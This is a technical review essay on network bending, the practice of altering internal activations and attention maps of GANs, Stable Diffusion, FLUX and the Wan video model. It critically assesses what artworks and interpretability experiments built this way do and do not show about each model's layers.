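The effects run from the whole face to its parts and then to texture and colour. Bau and colleagues found the same order using labels in a different kind of GAN, so the order is more credible than the individual labels here, which the researchers assigned by eye. They did not measure how often each effect occurs across many faces or compare it with the effect of a random group of the same size. Broad concedes that relying on aesthetic judgement limits the weight of the evaluation.

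Almost every group in the table also received a different operation, so we can't tell how much of each effect comes from the group and how much from the operation. Layer 15 has 32 units in three groups, and it is so close to the output that reducing any third of its units to a tenth of their strength might well make the colours fade. Comparing the group that was reduced with random thirds of the layer would show whether it has anything special to do with saturation.

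Broad's video artwork *Disembodied Gaze* (2020) provides better evidence for the eyes. To make it, he reversed the experiment in the table, ablating every group in the layer except the one for eyes. (The journal paper places this group in layer 6 in one figure and in layer 5 elsewhere.) The eyes came out perfectly formed, surrounded by texture resembling skin and hair. The experiment in the table showed that removing this group removes the eyes, and the video shows that they remain when it is the only group left in the layer. As with the inserted doors, random damage is very unlikely to produce such a result.

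The label "eyes" may be too narrow even for this group, because Broad also noticed a ghostly smile in the remaining texture. Either the group carries some information about the mouth, or the later layers add a mouth because faces with eyes usually have one. Similarly, when the group was ablated, the model filled the gap with skin, much as Bau and colleagues' church generator put walls where trees had been.

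### How artists worked with the filters

Other works made with bent generators show how much an effect depends on the picture being generated. In 2020 the band 0171 commissioned covers for a series of singles and an EP. Broad searched for the latent codes whose pictures came closest to photographs of the two members, then tried combinations of filters, some on whole layers and some on random units. A typical trial produced 20 pictures, and a promising setting produced 100 or 1,000 more. The band found the first results too dark and supplied more colourful photographs. Broad then reused the settings that had worked before, with the same weights and filters but new latent codes, and found that some no longer worked well without adjustment.

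*Fragments of Self* (2021) is a video based on a photograph of Broad. Smoothly varying random noise determines which units of one layer are set to zero in each frame. A single frame shows only a fragment of the face, but the person becomes recognisable when the video plays. The likeness doesn't seem to depend on any one small set of units in that layer, or it would vanish completely whenever those units were off. This is only an impression, because the viewer's memory also helps to join the fragments.

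Jennifer Sykes trained a generator on her family's old film slides and found groups of units that corresponded to the sky and the land. Her animation *The Offing* (2022) rotates these parts of the landscape. Clustering without labels is most useful in cases like hers, where no labelled dataset exists. Hans Brouwer connected the filters to music in *Ouroboromorphism* (2020), where a kick drum makes the image zoom and a snare drum shifts it sideways. For *You Are Here* (2020), Derrick Schultz rotated the activation maps of a generator of flower illustrations, passed the pictures through a second model, and used a third to slow the sequence down a thousandfold. It doesn't matter for these artworks whether the bent activations could ever occur naturally, but Broad and colleagues' argument about ablation depends on whether they could.

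### The church that lost its trees

Broad and colleagues altered one group of units in layer 3 of a StyleGAN2 church generator and compared the effects on a picture of a church behind trees. Setting the group to zero changed almost nothing, except that a small piece of roof behind the trees disappeared. Multiplying the same group by 5 removed the trees, revealed the church, and added gabled roofs on its left and right sides. From this example, the researchers conclude that ablation (setting units to zero) cannot by itself reveal what units do, because trained networks are highly redundant, and that a wide range of operations gives a better understanding.

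They direct this criticism at *GAN Dissection*, which they describe as testing individual units by removing them. This description is not quite fair, since Bau and colleagues also zeroed units in sets of 20 and forced units to high values. Still, the criticism applies to anyone who ablates a component, sees no change and concludes that it has no function.

A single threshold can produce the same pattern of results. Suppose a unit in a later layer computes ReLU(a − 0.5), where a is the activation of the unit we bend and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. On the picture we happen to test, a is 0.2.

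| Activation a | Normal output | After ablation | After multiplying a by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 4 |

In the first row, ablation changes nothing, because the later unit was already at zero. Multiplication raises a to 1, and the later unit then outputs 0.5, so multiplication may seem to have uncovered a hidden function.

Whether multiplication has revealed a real connection depends on pictures we have not looked at. If a reaches 0.9 on some natural pictures, the connection is real, and multiplication has revealed it on a picture where it was inactive. But ablation would also have revealed it on a picture where a is 0.9, by lowering the output from 0.4 to 0. If a never exceeds 0.5 on any natural picture, the later unit never responds to it in normal use. The output of 0.5 then shows only how the network reacts to a state it never reaches by itself. The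 first row of the table is the same in both cases, so we cannot distinguish them from that picture alone.

Measuring how large the activation a gets in the unaltered network would solve this problem. Broad and colleagues generated activation maps for 1,000 pictures for the clustering, so they could have compared the multiplied activations with the natural ones. The comparison would have to cover the group as a whole, because each of its roughly 100 units could stay within its own natural range while their combination never occurs in the unaltered network. Later experiments on other kinds of network have tested such off-distribution activations directly.

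The toy example also has no redundancy, since only one unit feeds the threshold. Redundancy may well be why ablation did so little to the church, but the two altered pictures do not show that it is, because they would look the same if the group were below a threshold in the picture of the church.

A less surprising reading is that the group contributes to roofs, which would explain why ablation removed a piece of roof and multiplication added large roofs. The trees may have disappeared because the enlarged building took up their space. Broad and colleagues remark that the new roofs "take precedence in the generative process". If this reading is right, ablation did point to the group's function, though faintly, and multiplication made it easier to see. Calling these units "tree units" because the trees vanished would then be a mistake.

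Testing intermediate factors would help to decide whether the large effect is an extension of what the group normally does. If the roofs grew steadily as the factor rose from 0 through 1 to 2 and then 5, that would suggest it is. If nothing happened until the factor reached 4, the result would more likely come from pushing activations outside the range the network normally handles. Multiplying other groups of the same size by 5 would show whether the trees are easily disrupted by any change of that size, and ablating the group on the pictures where it is most active would test ablation where it is most likely to have an effect.

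Broad and colleagues are therefore right that an ablation with no visible effect on one picture doesn't prove that the component is useless. Their claim that stronger or stranger operations reveal its function needs more support, because a strong enough change to almost any component will alter the picture.

### Training the inserted layer

All these filters are fixed, in that a person chooses the operation and its setting. *Hacking Generative Models with Differentiable Network Bending* replaces the filter with a small trainable network. Aldegheri, Rogalska and colleagues inserted this module into a GAN trained on pictures of butterflies, then trained only the module, to bring the butterflies closer to a text prompt such as "Brutalist anime robot".

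The training relies on CLIP, a separate model that turns both pictures and texts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for a picture and a text that match. If G₁ is the part of the generator before the module and G₂ the part after it, the bent picture is

u = G₂(f_θ(G₁(x)))

Here x is the latent code, f is the module and θ are its weights. Training adjusts θ to reduce the distance between CLIP's list for u and its list for the prompt. A second version of the training goal also pushes the pictures in a batch apart, which gives more varied colours and textures. Training takes 1,000 steps, or about three minutes on one graphics card. The results are odd hybrids, often with a butterfly's outline still visible.

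The simplest module has two convolutional layers. Inserted after layer 6 of the butterfly generator, where there are 64 units, it contains about 74,000 adjustable numbers, whereas multiplication by 5 has one. This difference matters for explaining the original network. If multiplying a group of units by 5 makes roofs appear, the information about roofs must come from the generator, since the number 5 contains none. But a module that turns butterflies into robots was trained for 1,000 steps to produce activations that make the later layers draw something CLIP matches with "robot", so the robot may depend very little on the units the module received as input.

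Such a module could still help show what the later layers can draw. The researchers gave some modules the coordinates of each point in the map so that the modules could treat the left and right of the picture differently. They expected the prompt "French flag" to produce three vertical stripes, but it did not. The later layers may be unable to draw such stripes from any input, or the module may not have learned to produce the right input in three minutes. To find out how much the original units contribute, researchers could train the same module on scrambled activations. If robots still appeared, the module and the later layers would be producing them with almost no help from the original units.

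## Bending Stable Diffusion and other image diffusion models

A bend in a diffusion model can act at each of 20 or 50 denoising steps, whereas a bend in a GAN acts only once per picture. Anyone bending a diffusion model therefore has to choose which steps to alter as well as which part of the network.

### How a change builds up or fades

How much a bend changes the result can depend heavily on its timing. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed picture called the latent. Suppose each of five steps moves one number in the latent half of the remaining way to 10. If a bend adds 4 after the first step, the other four steps shrink the added error to 2, 1, 0.5 and finally 0.25. If the bend adds 4 after the last step, the whole error remains. If it adds 4 after every step, the remaining errors add up to 4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 7.75.

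This assumes that the network's target stays at 10. In practice, the network computes the target from the latent it receives, so an early change can shift the target to a different picture. Later steps then build on the change instead of removing it.

A bend inside the network also acts more than once per step. As *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) explains, models that use classifier-free guidance evaluate the U-Net both with the prompt and without it. The program then exaggerates the difference between the two noise estimates:

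ε = ε₀ + g(ε_c − ε₀)

Here ε_c is the estimate with the prompt, ε₀ is the estimate without it, and g is the guidance scale, often about 7. If g is 7 and a bend shifts ε_c by a and ε₀ by b, the combined estimate shifts by 7a − 6b. The total shift is 1 if a and b are both 1, but 8 if a is 2 and b is 1. A bend that affects the two runs slightly differently can therefore have a large effect on the picture.

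### Operators on the latent

Dzwonczyk, Cella and Ban (2024), in *Network Bending of Diffusion Models for Audio-Visual Generation*, were the first to apply network bending to a diffusion model. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 50 denoising steps, to make videos that respond to music. They altered the latent itself, which has four channels of 64 by 64 numbers.

They describe this as bending the layers of the U-Net, numbered from 0 to 49. But Abuzuraiq and Pasquier inferred from the source code that the operations act at chosen denoising steps, which fits the numbering and the shape of the tensor. On this reading, "layer 40" is step 40, and the U-Net itself runs unaltered. The experiments can therefore show what the latent encodes and when the image forms, but not what any part of the U-Net does.

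The point-wise operators change each number x separately. Dzwonczyk and colleagues tried a range of settings for each operator and discarded those that gave black pictures. The table lists some results for the prompt "a floating orb".

| Operation | Step | Visible effect |
|---|---|---|
| x + 1 | 40 | Green tint |
| x + 1, on a random 5% of the numbers | 0 | New background colour |
| x · 10 | 49 | Stronger saturation |
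| 1 if x ≥ 0.1, otherwise 0 | 49 | Stained-glass look |
| 1/1000 − x | 0 | A different orb, over ocean water |

Adding a number to only the middle row of the latent put a green bar across the middle of the picture, so the latent has the same spatial layout as the image.

The tensor operators mix the four channels at each location. The rotation R1, for example, turns the numbers (z₁, z₂, z₃, z₄) into

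(z₁, z₂ cos θ − z₃ sin θ, z₂ sin θ + z₃ cos θ, z₄)

This rotation changes the channels' values without moving anything in the picture, whereas Broad and colleagues' rotation turned an activation map in the plane of the picture. At step 20 of generating a landscape, increasing θ from 0 to a full turn took the picture through yellow, green, blue, indigo, violet and red. The other three rotations, which pair the first channel with one of the others, each gave only a few colours. Hues form a circle, and a full turn of the second and third channels went through them in order, so these two channels probably carry much of the information about hue.

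At one angle, the image had a blue tint, and blue lakes replaced the valleys. The 30 remaining steps presumably turned the blue valleys into lakes, which look natural in a landscape.

The morphological operators, erosion and dilation, worked less well than they had in StyleGAN2. They gave more promising results when Dzwonczyk and colleagues subtracted the mean afterwards along a chosen dimension. This produced small multicoloured spheres around the orb early in the process and blurred the picture late in the process.

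### Sound as the control

The program generates a video one frame at a time. For each frame, it measures a feature of the accompanying 50 milliseconds of sound, rescales the measurement, and uses it as the operator's setting. In one video, the loudness of a solo piano sets the angle of R1 at step 40, from 0 to 2π. Colours emerge from a black-and-white mesh at each note and fade as the note decays. An angle of 2π is a full turn, which changes nothing, so the colours should be furthest from the original at half the maximum loudness.

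The mesh also moves when the piano is silent, because the starting noise changes from frame to frame. For frame i of k, the noise is

A sin(2πi/k) + B cos(2πi/k)

where A and B are two fixed samples of noise. The squares of the sine and cosine always add up to 1, so the mixture has the same variance as ordinary noise, and neighbouring frames start from similar noise. One frame takes about a second on a fast graphics card, so a minute of video at 20 frames per second takes about 20 minutes.

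Dzwonczyk, Cella and Ban (2025) extended the method in *Generating Music Reactive Videos by Applying Network Bending to Stable Diffusion*. Some of the newer videos use features from EnCodec, a neural network that compresses sound, instead of a hand-picked quantity such as loudness. These features control a tensor operation or a rotation in six planes, one for each pair of the four channels. The bend acts at step 1, when the shapes in the picture can still change.

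### Early bends and new seeds

Bends at the earliest steps had the most dramatic effects. Dzwonczyk and colleagues call some of these effects "scene changes" because the picture stays coherent but shows something else. With ambiguous prompts, they also found "semantic shifts". The prompt "a photo of a crane" normally produced a construction crane, but after a rotation at step 0 it produced a bird. They suggest that the meanings of a word may be arranged in the latent space so that a geometric operation leads from one to another, though they call this idea extremely preliminary.

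A simpler explanation is that these changes have the same effect as choosing a new seed. Before the first step, the latent consists of independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution. Rotating these numbers or flipping their signs leaves their distribution unchanged, and the inversion in the table is almost a pure change of sign because 1/1000 is so small. The program could therefore have drawn the altered noise with another seed. A new seed normally gives a new composition, and with an ambiguous prompt the new image can show the other meaning.

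Rotating the initial noise therefore can't make birds more common on average over many seeds. It might still switch the meaning of "crane" more often than a new seed does, because the rotated noise is related to the original. Researchers could test the geometric idea by comparing how often a crane becomes a bird after a rotation and after a change of seed.

### Picking a layer in ComfyUI

Abuzuraiq and Pasquier's plugin bends layers inside the U-Net. It runs in ComfyUI, a program in which users build an image generator by connecting boxes called nodes. One node displays the model as an expandable tree, in which the user picks a layer, identified by a path such as diffusion_model.middle_block.0.in_layers. The plugin then inserts an operator that transforms the layer's output. Another node displays the activation maps, so the user can compare them with and without the bend.

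Bending can also target the text embeddings or the decoder instead of the denoising network. Changing the text embeddings alters the guidance the network receives but leaves the network itself intact. The decoder runs once, after the last denoising step, so no later step can correct or build on a change made there.

Abuzuraiq and Pasquier made their portraits by rotating layer activations in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 20 steps and a guidance scale of 7. The U-Net runs twice per step, so the rotation acts on 40 sets of activations. Each run computes new maps from the current latent, so the rotations don't add up to 40 turns. But the skip connections deliver unrotated maps, so later blocks have to combine information in two orientations.

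In *Diffusion Bending Demo (v0.1)*, an online version of the tool, visitors can apply quarter turns to individual layers. Abuzuraiq's project page has a similar series of portraits, made by multiplying the activations of different layers by various factors, and an example from the newer model SDXL-Turbo, made by adding numbers from −10 to 30 in a middle layer. The pictures come without a description or a measurement of what each layer changed.

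### How normalisation can cancel a bend

Multiplication and addition are also risky ways to compare layers, because these networks contain normalisation layers. A normalisation layer subtracts the mean m of a group of activations and divides by their standard deviation s:

norm(x) = (x − m) / s

For the activations 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 2. The table shows what happens to them after different bends.

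| Bend | Activations | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 3, 4, 5, 7 | −1.5, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1.5 |
| All multiplied by 5 | 5, 15, 20, 25, 35 | −1.5, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1.5 |
| 10 added to all | 11, 13, 14, 15, 17 | −1.5, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1.5 |
| All multiplied by −1 | −1, −3, −4, −5, −7 | 1.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5, −1.5 |
| Only the last multiplied by 5 | 1, 3, 4, 5, 35 | −0.67, −0.52, −0.44, −0.36, 1.99 |

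The first two bends disappear completely, no matter how important the layer is. The last bend affects all five numbers, although the user changed only one. Normalisation layers usually then apply a trained factor and offset, but these are fixed and can't restore the lost information.

In Stable Diffusion, the order of operations determines whether later steps cancel the effect of a bend. In the published code, a residual block of the U-Net normalises its input, applies a non-linear function and runs a convolution. It then adds a time signal e, which encodes the current denoising step, and normalises again. After another non-linear function and a second convolution, it adds the result to the block's original input. A path ending in "in_layers.2" refers to the first convolution.

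Let h be the output of that convolution. Adding 10 to all of h has no effect, because the second normalisation subtracts it again. Multiplying h by 5 gives

norm(5h + e) = norm(h + e/5)

Multiplying the output of a block's first convolution by five may change the picture, but only in the way that cutting the time signal to a fifth would. This tests how much the block relies on knowing the denoising step. Multiplying the output of the second convolution changes that convolution's share of the block's final sum, because the block adds the output to its input before any further normalisation.

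Diffusion transformers have the same property. Tokhchukov, Mirzoeva and colleagues (2026), in *Calibri*, write each half of a transformer layer as a sum, in which the layer normalises its input x before processing it and adding the result back. If F is the processing, multiplying x by 5 gives

5x + F(norm(5x)) = 5(x + F(norm(x))/5)

Multiplying the whole stream by 5 weakens this layer and all later ones, because each now contributes a fifth as much relative to x as it did before.

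### Bypassing one layer at a time

Skipping a layer avoids this problem, since it removes the layer's own contribution and leaves the rest of the sum as it was. Avrahami, Patashnik and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Flow*, did this for every layer of FLUX, a diffusion transformer with 57 layers. They generated 64 pictures from 64 varied prompts, then generated them again with one layer bypassed, and repeated this for each layer. They define a layer's vitality as

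vitality(ℓ) = 1 − (1/k) Σ d(M(s, p), M₋ℓ(s, p))

where k is the number of pictures, M(s, p) is the normal picture for seed s and prompt p, M₋ℓ(s, p) is the picture without layer ℓ, and d is their similarity according to DINOv2, a separate image-recognition network.

Ten layers stood out when bypassed: 0, 1, 2, 17, 18, 25, 28, 53, 54 and 56. When layer 0 was bypassed, the model produced only noise. Bypassing layer 18 changed the overall structure and the subject's identity, while bypassing layer 56 changed the textures and fine details. Bypassing layer 5 or 52 made little difference.

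In the supplement to the 2025 version, Avrahami and colleagues repeated the ranking with three other similarity measures. Eight of the ten layers were in the top ten on all four measures, so the ranking depends little on the choice of measure.

In a second experiment, the researchers edited a picture by generating a new one from a changed prompt while copying attention keys and values from the original run. Copying them only in the vital layers gave an image similarity of 0.92 to the original, compared with 0.72 for only the non-vital layers, although there are far more of those. Copying them in all layers raised the similarity to 0.98, but the new prompt then had little effect on the image. The vital layers therefore carry information that can preserve a picture, which bypassing layers alone would not have shown.

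Vitality measures how much the picture changes, whether for better or worse. Tokhchukov and colleagues bypassed FLUX's layers in the same way, with 64 prompts and five seeds, but scored the pictures with a model trained on human preferences. Removing certain layers raised the score. The researchers also multiplied each layer's output by factors between 0 and 1.5, and for every layer, at least one factor gave a higher score than leaving the output unchanged.

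Some of these gains could be luck, because there were six factors to choose from. But a search for the best combination of 57 factors, one per layer, raised the score on a second preference model from 11.41 to 13.29 on a separate set of prompts. Two hundred raters preferred the adjusted FLUX model 51.9% of the time and the original 40.8%. So a layer can affect the picture and still be too strong for the best result.

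The distinction between change and damage may also explain an apparent conflict between two studies. FLUX has 19 double-stream layers, which process text and image with separate weights, followed by 38 single-stream layers, which process them together. By the numbering in *DiFuse* (2026), five of the ten vital layers are single-stream. But *HierarchicalPrune* (2025) found that removing parts of single-stream layers barely affected quality, while removing parts of early double-stream layers reduced it substantially. Removing parts of a single-stream layer may change a picture's textures without making the picture worse. The two studies also used different versions of FLUX, which may behave differently.

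A layer's role does not carry over from one model to another. In Stable Diffusion 3, Avrahami and colleagues found only four vital layers: 0, 7, 8 and 9. *Breaking the Lock-in* (2026) describes a different intervention, weakening the constant part of the signal in a chosen block. In both FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the choice of block determined which attributes of the picture shifted, but the pairing of blocks and attributes differed between the two models.

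### Large channels and learned features

Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026) tested parts smaller than a layer in *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*. They studied channels whose activations are far larger than the rest. In five diffusion transformers, they zeroed either the channels with the largest activations or the same number with the smallest, at every layer and step. The pictures collapsed in the first case and changed little in the second.

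Zeroing the smallest channels is a weak control because it hardly changes values that are already near zero. Because of normalisation, zeroing a very large channel also amplifies all the others, which may partly explain the collapse. In the last row of the normalisation table, setting the activation of 35 to zero spreads the other four almost seven times as far apart.

In their second experiment, Turri and colleagues copied channels between runs instead of setting them to zero. They generated pictures from two prompts with the same starting noise, then copied the 1,024 largest channels in the middle layers from the first run into the second. In FLUX.1-schnell, a version of FLUX that needs only a few steps, the result was almost identical to the first picture, with a similarity of 96.3 out of 100, against 3.1 for the second. When they copied the channels only where the main subject was, the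 similarities were 42.4 and 47.5, so the result combined both pictures. This is much better evidence that the channels carry the content of the picture. But 1,024 is a third of the model's channels, so the experiment doesn't show that a few channels are enough.

A concept may also be spread over many channels, each of which contributes to several concepts. Researchers therefore train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a sum of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 150 sparse autoencoders. They point out that being able to interpret a feature doesn't show that it can control what the model generates, and they built a benchmark of 100 target concepts to test control separately.

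*DifFRACT* uses a related network, the transcoder, which predicts the output of a feed-forward part from its input. The researchers replaced the feed-forward part with its transcoder and multiplied the activations of chosen features by a factor α.

One experiment measured the effect of timing in FLUX.1-schnell, which made each picture in four steps. Suppressing the text features for "cat" in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of the pictures, while suppressing them in the last two removed it from none. Someone who had tried only the late steps might have concluded that the features have nothing to do with cats. The result fits an analysis of 20 image features, in which text accounted for 89.9% of the calculated influence on those features at the first step and 5.4% at the last.

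Models differ in how sensitive they are to early changes. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) describes the effect of removing sink tokens, positions that attract an unusually large share of attention. In Infinity-2B, which builds a picture in successive stages instead of denoising it, removing one sink token from the first stage onwards cut the score for following the prompt from 64.56 to 11.37. Starting the removal at a later stage left the score at 62.90 or higher. FLUX showed no such drop for any of the tokens tested.

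*DifFRACT* also shows that an object can depend on certain features even though suppressing them is not enough to replace it with another object. Suppressing the dog features removed the dog from 29 of 36 pictures but produced a cat in only one. Inverting a feature that seemed to prevent cats from appearing produced no cats by itself. Doing both at lower strengths turned the dog into a cat in 36.1% of the pictures.

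Setting α to 0 would switch a feature off, but the researchers used −60 for the dog features alone and −20 in the combined test, which pushes the activation far in the opposite direction. The missing dogs therefore show that the picture is sensitive to these features, but not how much the features contribute at their normal strength.

FLUX tends to make some objects red even when the prompt asks for another colour, as with "a white stop sign". For a stricter comparison in the colour experiments, the researchers suppressed a feature for red and three other features, varying only how they chose those three. They tested each selection method on eight prompts with 30 seeds each.

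| Choice of the three other features | Requested color appears | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Most active on the words of the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Most active compared with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Traced back from the red feature | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The last method calculates which earlier features contribute most to the red one. Its colour advantage over the method in the row above is not statistically significant, but it destroyed fewer objects. Without the second column, a user could mistake general damage for control over colour. Even the last method destroyed the strawberry with all 30 random seeds for the prompt "a blue strawberry on a white plate". The features that make a strawberry red also seem to help make it a strawberry.

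## Bending the attention maps of a video model

Most of the bends described so far alter activations. Cole and Grierson instead altered attention maps, which determine how much each part of a video draws on each word of the prompt. Their tool, AttentionBender, appeared in April 2026 and works on the 1.3-billion-parameter version of the open video model Wan 2.1. They tested whether shifting, enlarging or flipping a word's map would do the same to the thing the word describes in the video. The thing followed these changes only roughly, and it often fell apart.

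An earlier method, described in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Cross Attention to Unlock Zero Shot Editing* (2024), steers video models through cross-attention to control the shape, position and movement of objects. AttentionBender is closer to Broad and colleagues' filters for StyleGAN2, because it applies a fixed operation to each attention map as if the map were a small picture.

### From a table of weights to a small video

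Wan compresses a video before denoising it. According to the model's technical report, *Wan* (2025), a video of 1 + T frames, each H pixels high and W pixels wide, becomes a grid of

(1 + T/4) × H/16 × W/16

positions. Cole and Grierson generated 25 frames of 368 by 640 pixels, which gives 7 × 23 × 40 = 6,440 positions. The first of the seven slices stands for the first frame, and each of the others stands for four frames. The prompt enters as a sequence of 512 tokens, which are words, parts of words or padding. A cross-attention map is therefore a table with 6,440 rows and 512 columns, and the column for "horse" holds one weight for every position in the video.

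AttentionBender changes the table in five steps:

1. Intercept the map. The tool can do this before or after the softmax, and in the experiments it did so after.
2. Reshape each column into 7 slices of 23 by 40 weights.
3. Rotate, shift, scale, flip, blur, sharpen or multiply each slice. If this leaves an empty edge, fill it by repeating the values at the border.
4. Optionally renormalise, so that the weights at each position add up to 1 again.
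5. Flatten the slices back into columns and multiply the table by the value vectors as usual.

The model has 30 layers with 12 attention heads each, so it computes 360 such maps for every word at every denoising step. In *Attention of a Kiss*, Cole and Grierson (2025) had displayed these maps without bending them. When a cat played with a ball, the maps for "cat" and "ball" overlapped, and the map for "romantic" spread over the whole scene. A word's map is therefore not a clean outline of one object, and moving it can affect several things at once.

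### A sweep of 4,560 videos

The five prompts describe a rose in a vase, a galloping horse, a pirate ship in a storm, an actor walking towards the camera, and a kiss. Each setting used three random seeds per prompt, producing 15 videos. Every video took ten denoising steps. The configuration in the paper's appendix lists 303 settings. With the unaltered baseline, that makes 304 × 15 = 4,560 videos, divided very unevenly among the operations.

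| Operation | Settings | Videos | Restricted to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 192 | 2,880 | Main word, steps, layers |
| Sharpen | 60 | 900 | Steps, layers |
| Translate (horizontally or vertically) | 24 | 360 | – |
| Rotate | 10 | 150 | Main word |
| Amplify | 10 | 150 | Main word |
| Blur | 5 | 75 | – |
| Flip (horizontally or vertically) | 2 | 30 | – |
| None | 1 | 15 | – |

Almost two thirds of the videos are tests of scaling. All of the sweep's findings about steps and layers come from scaling and sharpening. Each kind of flip has only 15 videos.

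Cole and Grierson compared the videos by eye, in a grid with the unaltered versions at the top. They took no quantitative measurements, such as how far the horse moved when they moved its map. They were aiming for what they call "material intimacy", a practical feel for the model. They acknowledge that their findings rest on their own expert practice and on one model in one configuration, and they don't present them as general laws.

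### Shifting, scaling and rotating

Translating the maps of all words moved the main content in the expected direction, from left to right as the horizontal setting went from −0.5 to 0.5. In one video the rose ended up intact on the right, but at many neighbouring settings the subject smeared, broke up, or dissolved and formed again.

Scaling the maps by 1.04 made the pirate ship slightly larger, and bigger factors deformed it. Cole and Grierson conclude that scaling works only within a narrow range, but their settings are too far apart to show how narrow. On a grid 40 positions wide, a factor of 1.04 moves the outer columns by less than one position. The next factor in the configuration, about 1.43, moves them by more than eight, and the ship could break up anywhere between the two. The rotations are also too far apart. The five angles are evenly spaced from −90 to 90 degrees, so the smallest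 nonzero rotation is 45 degrees. Outputs were less coherent at larger angles, and rotation affected the nearly round rose less than the asymmetrical scenes.

Some of the damage may come from repetition. When the bend covers all layers and steps, the tool applies it 300 times per video, and the model computes each new map from the current state of the video. If a shifted map moves the horse to the right, the next map will probably peak further right, and the tool will shift that one too. This would smear the horse across the frame.

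Repeated flips should behave differently, because two flips cancel out. If the first flip moves part of the horse to the other side, the second moves some of it back, and the picture should become more symmetrical. One of the horizontally flipped videos is strikingly symmetrical. Flipping the maps in a single layer at a single step would test this explanation, but the sweep did not include that.

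Blurring a map averages the word weights of neighbouring positions, so the prompt influences them in more similar ways. This does not blur the video, but it made fur, leaves and faces smoother while leaving the composition largely the same. Sharpening made petals, sails and faces more detailed and also affected the background, for example by adding more of a city behind the actor.

### Why a flipped map cannot turn a horse upside down

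Flipping the attention maps horizontally broadly mirrored the layout, with a lot of distortion. Scenes stayed upright after a vertical flip, with petals above stems, horses' heads above their feet, and the sky above the ground. In the horse video, an eye and a mane remained recognisable, but the nose looked like a hoof.

Cole and Grierson infer a division of labour. In their view, cross-attention sets the rough placement of things, while the value vectors and the feed-forward layers "likely enforce" their usual appearance. To see whether the flip supports this, we can write out the attention formula for a single position i:

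o_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

Here A_ij is the weight of token j at position i, and v_j is the value vector of token j. The value vector has no index i, so the vector for "horse" is the same at the top of the frame as at the bottom. If m(i) is the mirror image of position i, flipping all the maps of one layer gives

o′_i = Σ_j A_m(i)j v_j = o_m(i)

Each position receives the mixture of word vectors that its mirror image would have received without the flip. Suppose a position near the top takes 90% from "rose" and 10% from "vase", and its mirror image near the bottom takes 20% from "rose" and 80% from "vase". After the flip, the upper position takes 20% from "rose" and 80% from "vase". A model that followed the flipped maps perfectly would draw a vase above a rose, with both the right way up. The single word "horse" covers the whole animal, so flipping its map can only change how much each position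 takes from "horse".

Word vectors can encode orientation, as they presumably would for the prompt "an upside-down horse", but flipping an attention map doesn't change them. The prompts also don't mention stems or the sky, so neither has its own map to flip.

The flip was therefore never likely to invert the horse, whatever the value vectors and the feed-forward layers do. Moving the word weights is not enough to invert an object, so the object's orientation must depend on something else, but the flip does not show that it depends on either of the parts that Cole and Grierson name.

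The design of the layer is a better clue, and it suggests that self-attention is a more likely source of the upright horse, perhaps together with feed-forward layers that act on its output. The value vectors are the same everywhere, and the feed-forward part processes each position separately, so neither can compare the position of the head with that of the feet. Self-attention can, because it moves information between positions and uses a signal that encodes where they are. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?*, found that this signal makes attention in the same Wan model weaken with distance. Reversing the vertical part of the signal would test whether self-attention keeps the horse upright.

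### How "amplify" survives renormalisation

The amplify operation multiplies every weight in a map by a factor c. The main text of the paper describes the maps as renormalised after each operation, but then amplifying all words should have no effect. The weights at each position add up to 1, so after multiplication they add up to c, and dividing by the new total gives

c·A_ij / Σ_j c·A_ij = A_ij

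Yet factors below 1 often reduced surface detail in the videos, and factors above 1 increased texture and contrast. At a factor of 2, the movement sometimes became faster or more erratic.

A possible explanation is in the appendix, where the configuration contains the line "renormalize: false". Without renormalisation, the output of cross-attention becomes c·o_i. The amplify operation then makes the prompt's contribution stronger or weaker everywhere in the frame, but does not change how that contribution is distributed among words or positions, at least within the layer where it acts.

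The guidance scale also differs between the appendix and the main text, at 4.5 in one and 6.5 in the other, and the appendix lists amplify factors only up to 1.5. But the appendix's settings add up to exactly 4,560 videos, and amplify could hardly have worked on all words with renormalisation on, so renormalisation was most likely off.

This makes little difference to the other operations when they apply to all words. Flips and whole-position shifts only move complete sets of weights, each of which adds up to 1. Rotation, scaling and blurring average such sets, and the averages also add up to 1.

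Renormalisation matters when only one word is bent. Suppose a position gives "horse" a weight of 0.3 and all other tokens together 0.7, and the moved map raises the weight of "horse" to 0.6. With renormalisation, the weights become 0.46 for "horse" and 0.54 for the rest. Without it, they add up to 1.3, so the bend changes how strongly the whole prompt acts at that position as well as where "horse" acts.

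### Placement and appearance

Other experiments test more directly whether cross-attention determines where objects appear while other parts of the model determine how they look. Li and colleagues studied a video in which a basketball falls and bounces. In the first few of 50 denoising steps, the cross-attention maps for "basketball" highlighted several candidate regions in each frame. By about the fifth step, they had converged on a single path.

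The researchers then scored each cross-attention head on how early its map settled on the ball's final path and how much the head contributed to the model's prediction along that path. Zeroing the heads that scored high on both made the path collapse, while zeroing heads whose maps followed the path but contributed little only shifted the ball's starting position slightly. A head's map can therefore make it look as if the head controls the motion when it has little influence.

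Zeroing the heads whose maps did not show the path changed the ball's size but barely affected its motion, as long as the heads in the first two layers stayed on. Li and colleagues conclude that these heads mainly affect static content, such as the appearance of the ball and the background. So cross-attention seems to contribute to appearance as well as placement, though the main analysis used one prompt and one seed.

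*Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports a similar result for images. Removing one cross-attention head's link to the words for a spatial relation cut the share of correct layouts from 67% to 33%. Removing another head's link to the words for an object cut the share of correct shapes from 90% to 76%. The same removals in other heads had almost no effect.

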